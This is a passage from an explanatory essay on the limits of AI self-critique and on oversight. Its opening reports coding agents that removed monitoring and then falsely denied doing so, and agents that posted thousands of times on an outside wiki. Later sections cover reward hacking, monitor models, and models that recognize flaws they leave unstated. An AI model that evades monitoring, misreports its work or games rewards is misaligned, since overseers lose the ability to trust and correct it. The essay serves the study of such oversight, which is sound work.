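The agents may also have been confused. If they believed that they had permission, they made a rule-based mistake rather than a violation. The denial could also have been an error, if the agent described what it expected to have done instead of checking what it had changed, much as the research agent reported checks that did not appear in its record.

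The third possibility is that the agent knew it had removed the monitoring and lied about it. The agent had considered whether to keep the monitoring, so it is less likely to have overlooked the issue, but it could still have lost track of what it did afterwards.

OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet and is developing tests of whether models tend to evade monitoring. Repeated trials could distinguish between confusion, concealment and over-persistence in a way that one false statement can't. Confusion would be more likely if agents misreported the removal of unimportant features just as often. False reports that were mostly about monitoring, and more common when nobody seemed likely to check, would suggest concealment. Over-persistence would be the better explanation if the false reports stopped once an honest answer could no longer delay the task.

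Good results on one test of misbehaviour don't rule out incidents like these. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, questioned how much the result showed. The October incidents arose from routine coding instructions, a different situation from the one in the test.

### Errors missing from the record

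Public accounts of AI incidents, like diaries of human error, include only what somebody noticed, and many also depend on a company's decision to disclose. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

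*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an automated system that reviews tens of millions of interactions with OpenAI's internal coding agents and has found problems that staff had not reported. But the reviewer is also a language model, so it may miss some of the errors that the agents miss.

Wang and colleagues did not count mistakes the agents recovered from, so their data cover the errors agents missed but not those they caught. These recoveries may be common, since Bi and colleagues point out that capable agents can repair early errors before they cause a failure. Researchers would need to count both caught and missed errors to calculate a detection rate.

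Experts who read the records can miss errors too, especially if an agent relies on a false fact that none of its sources contradict. One way to estimate how many errors reviewers have missed is to compare two independent reviews. If one reviewer finds a errors, the other finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is:

N = ab / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors and the other 50, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. But this assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently and that each could have found any error. If there were another 50 errors that neither could recognize, they would find the same 80, and the estimate would still be 100.

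## What follows for oversight that relies on self-critique

Developers use self-critique to train models as well as to check a model's answers. An error that the model misses in an answer affects that answer and whatever people build on it. If the same critique is used in training, the model may learn to repeat the error.

### Critique against written principles

Anthropic developed a method called Constitutional AI to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe two stages of training:

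1. A model answers a prompt written to provoke a harmful response. It criticizes its answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrites the answer. It repeats this up to four times, and the researchers train a model on the rewritten answers.
2. The newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and use its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

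Human raters preferred the resulting models to models trained on human labels for harm. The method also needs much less human work, since a short list of principles replaces tens of thousands of labels.

If a critique misses harmful text in the first stage, that text stays in the examples the model learns to imitate. A misjudgement in the second stage can spread further, because the preference model may learn it and reward every answer that has the same fault. When Bai and colleagues trained a model for too long, it became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

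The principles also limit what a critique can find. A critique that checks only for harm won't reveal that an answer treats a fathom as five feet instead of six.

Bai and colleagues noticed that the model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without a critique. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique could mislead an overseer about what was wrong with the original answer.

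### Rewarding a model with its own judgments

A model can also provide the whole training reward. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score each one out of five. They then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. It did not improve at maths or logical reasoning. This may be partly because the scoring instructions covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but did not directly mention correctness.

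Another approach rewards each attempt that matches the model's most common answer to the question. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let p be the share of attempts that give the most common answer, and β the strength of a penalty for departing from the model's current behaviour. If training made the most of the reward in one round, the share would become:

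p′ = pk / (pk + 1 − p), where k = e^(1/β)

If β is 1, an answer's share of the model's attempts rises from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training moves the share in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model that wrongly takes a fathom to be five feet in six attempts out of ten will learn to do so nearly every time. If it already does so every time, all its attempts earn the same reward and training doesn't change the error.

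In an experiment by He and colleagues, a small model trained on single maths problems with a reward for confidence became more certain of its original answer on 22 of 25 problems. It went from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On a large set of problems, training by majority vote at first matched training with an answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a model that, after such a collapse, wrote essentially random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. It earned a high reward because its attempts agreed.

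Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the damage from faulty rewards depends more on the pattern of a checker's errors than on their number. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without the reversals. In another, a checker rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended up at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model could learn to exploit that error because it was predictable, unlike the random reversals. Self-critique tends to miss particular types of error, so it is riskier than a checker that errs at random if the model can learn to produce the errors that self-critique misses.

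Majority-vote rewards are often more accurate than the votes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was right for 37% of questions at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right. When the most common answer was wrong, most wrong answers still differed from it, so they correctly earned no reward. The other 8% of rewards either credited a popular wrong answer, which is likely to be a stable error, or gave no credit to a right one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in such rewards share a component across a batch of problems. If they don't, they should largely cancel out.

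A little outside checking can prevent much of the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that used Lean to check the majority answer before rewarding it. One model trained this way averaged 35.4 on nine tests, compared with 35.6 when trained with an answer key. In another study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random.

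### Flaws that a model recognizes but does not state

People who oversee a model often read its critique instead of checking the whole answer. This works only if the model states the flaws it recognizes. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training models to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe a flaw (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game.

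One experiment compared models' ability to recognize flaws with their ability to state them, using two methods of choosing between two summaries. The first method took the summary that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. In the second, the model criticized both summaries, people judged the criticisms, and the summary with the less serious valid criticism was chosen. The ratings led to better summaries than the critiques did, which suggests that the models had information about quality that they did not state. This gap was about the same for small and large models.

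The result depended on the task. Critiques worked better than ratings for addition and reading comprehension. A rating can also be right for reasons unrelated to any particular flaw. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the style of a less careful writer.

Later studies also found that a correct verdict can come with a poor explanation. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier test for counting a critique as good whenever its verdict was right, and instead measures whether the critique leads to a better solution. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that models' critiques of maths solutions were often brief and repeated the original reasoning. When Shao and colleagues trained their proof checker to stop inventing faults, its explanations improved but its scores did not become more accurate. These studies used different measures from those of Saunders and colleagues,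 so they don't show whether the gap between recognizing and stating flaws has narrowed.

An overseer could ask for a rating as well as a critique. A low rating with no stated flaw would be a reason for a person to look more closely.

The critiques still helped reviewers find about 50% more flaws in summaries, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models were also better at criticizing their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find.

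### Testing a monitor on its own errors

A coding agent may write a change to a program and then decide whether to approve it. If it approves a faulty change and no one else looks, the fault goes into the software, and the agent may build on it in later steps. Asking for approval in the same conversation is easy to set up, and Khullar and colleagues point out that it can take less computation because the model can reuse what it has already computed. But self-attribution bias makes this kind of review more lenient.

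The bias is much weaker for other models' work, so a developer who tests the reviewer on a fixed set of outside examples may choose the wrong approval threshold. Suppose a reviewer has an AUROC of 0.99 in testing but 0.89 on its own code, close to the values Khullar and colleagues found. The developer sets the threshold to reject 5% of working code. If ratings follow normal curves with equal spread, and the bias only raises the ratings of faulty code, the reviewer will catch about 95% of faulty code in testing but only about 54% in use.

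A realistic test of self-critique would use errors the model made itself, not injected ones, in the kind of conversation it has in normal use. It would also need plenty of correct work to measure false alarms, and an outside check to establish which work was correct.

Khullar and colleagues used simple, short tasks, so it is uncertain how strong the bias would be in a long project. They recommend reviewing the work in a new conversation.

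### What a self-check leaves behind

Here is an invented example of how self-checking changes the mix of errors. An agent makes 100 errors, and its self-check catches 80% of the slips, 30% of the lapses and 20% of the mistakes. The agent corrects every error it catches and introduces no new ones.

| Type | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left | Share of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 60 | 48 | 12 | 28% |
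| Lapses | 15 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 25% |
| Mistakes | 25 | 5 | 20 | 47% |
| Total | 100 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 100% |

After the self-check, mistakes make up 47% of the remaining errors, up from 25%. If an independent outside check then catches 60% of the remaining errors, 17 of the original 100 will be left, compared with 40 if there had been no self-check.

The outside check may miss some of the same errors, especially if it is another model, since Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar errors. If it can't detect half of the 42.5 remaining errors and catches 60% of the others, about 30 errors will be left instead of 17.

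Therefore, neither the errors that a self-check misses nor the ones it catches are a representative sample of all errors. In this example, 83% of the caught errors are slips and only 9% are mistakes, so a developer who studied a log of the agent's corrections would conclude that mistakes were a minor problem.

The same selection can make an outside check look better than it is. Suppose the check catches 90% of slips, 60% of lapses and 30% of mistakes. It would catch about 71% of the original 100 errors, but only 54% of those the self-check missed. Developers should therefore test an outside check on errors the self-check missed.

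Self-critique is still worth using. It removes more than half of the errors in this example, costs little compared with an expert's time, and can be applied to far more work than people could read. It can be especially effective when an answer is easier to check than to produce. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) trained models on number puzzles and integration problems using the models' own judgments instead of an answer key. When Qwen 2.5 7B also wrote its own practice problems, it improved by 8% and surpassed GPT-4o on the integration problems.

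Shao and colleagues' proof-writing model also benefited from checking its own work. It revised each proof until it gave the proof full marks or had made eight attempts, and the proofs improved as the researchers allowed more attempts. When it used its own scores to choose the best of 32 proofs, the ones it chose were clearly better than average. The proofs in this experiment were graded by the researchers' trained verifier, not by mathematicians.

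### Matching checks to types of error

A self-check misses some types of error more than others, so the most useful additional check is one that compares the model's work with information the model didn't have.

| Type of error | Suitable check | What the check can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A new calculation, a calculator or a test | Slips in steps or cases that it doesn't cover |
| Lapse | A list of requirements, written from the request before reading the answer | Requirements missing from the list |
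| Rule-based mistake | Worked examples, tests or a second method | A wrong rule that gives the right result in every case tried |
| Knowledge-based mistake | A reliable source | Claims that nobody thinks to look up |
| Misunderstood goal | The person who made the request | Needs that the person hasn't thought of |
| Violation | A record of the agent's actions | Actions that the record leaves out |

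Checking the work in a new conversation can help with any of these types of error if the model judges its own work too leniently. This is easy enough to do routinely, but it doesn't replace the other checks because it adds no knowledge.

A checklist for self-critique should be based on the request, because one based on the answer will omit whatever the answer omits. Similarly, if a model misunderstands the request and also writes the tests, the tests can contain the same misunderstanding. A person can reduce this risk by confirming the goal and the expected results before the work begins, which usually takes less time than reviewing all the work afterwards.

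For violations, training a model to confess can help, but a record of what it did doesn't depend on its honesty.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check high-risk medications before a patient receives them, but the evidence that this prevents errors is weaker than the practice's widespread use suggests. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. This 29% reduction amounts to only about one fewer error per 1,160 medications, and the researchers who ran the study questioned whether the difference mattered clinically.

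*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most studies comparing the two did not define independent checking or measure how well staff followed it, so the poor results may reflect how nurses carry out the checks rather than double-checking itself.

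In an independent check, the second nurse works out the details without relying on the first. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* contrasts this with "primed" checking, in which the nurses confirm the details together. It warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show which kind took place. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure.

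In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Nearly half checked the dose, but fewer than 30% completed any other item. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and the same share noticed that the drug was the wrong type or strength.

When a model reviews an answer with the original reasoning in view, that reasoning may bias the review. To make the review more independent, a developer could have the model work from the request and the sources before it sees the answer. The developer could also require a result and supporting evidence for each item, since a general statement that the work passed may hide skipped items.

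### When responsibility spreads through a team

A second checker can also make the first less careful, if each relies on the other. The report on oncology nurses lists this diffusion of responsibility among the concerns about double-checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar problem in teams of AI agents.

In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but catching that many would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coding agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

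With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The difference was 35 to 36 points for two other models, but only about 1 to 5 points for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A model's results in one kind of team therefore don't reliably predict its results in another.

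Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned parts. They were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across all the models, teams scored 24 points below single agents, but only 4 points below once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. One weakness of the analysis is that the language model that identified the behaviours from the agents' records had access to the outcome of each run. Another is that, in the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

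Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some teams but not others. The most reliable remedy combined two changes:

- The manager made one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file.
- The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work.

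On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to about the level of single agents. It also worked for most models on the news task, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. The safety lead made it more likely that someone tested the whole program and fixed the problems they found. The document had little effect on testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

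The results come only from Claude models. A lower safety score partly reflects a different choice between two conflicting goals rather than an error. The safety lead could act on problems that the other agents had ignored, but it was the same model as they were, so it had no additional knowledge to help it recognize a mistake they all shared.
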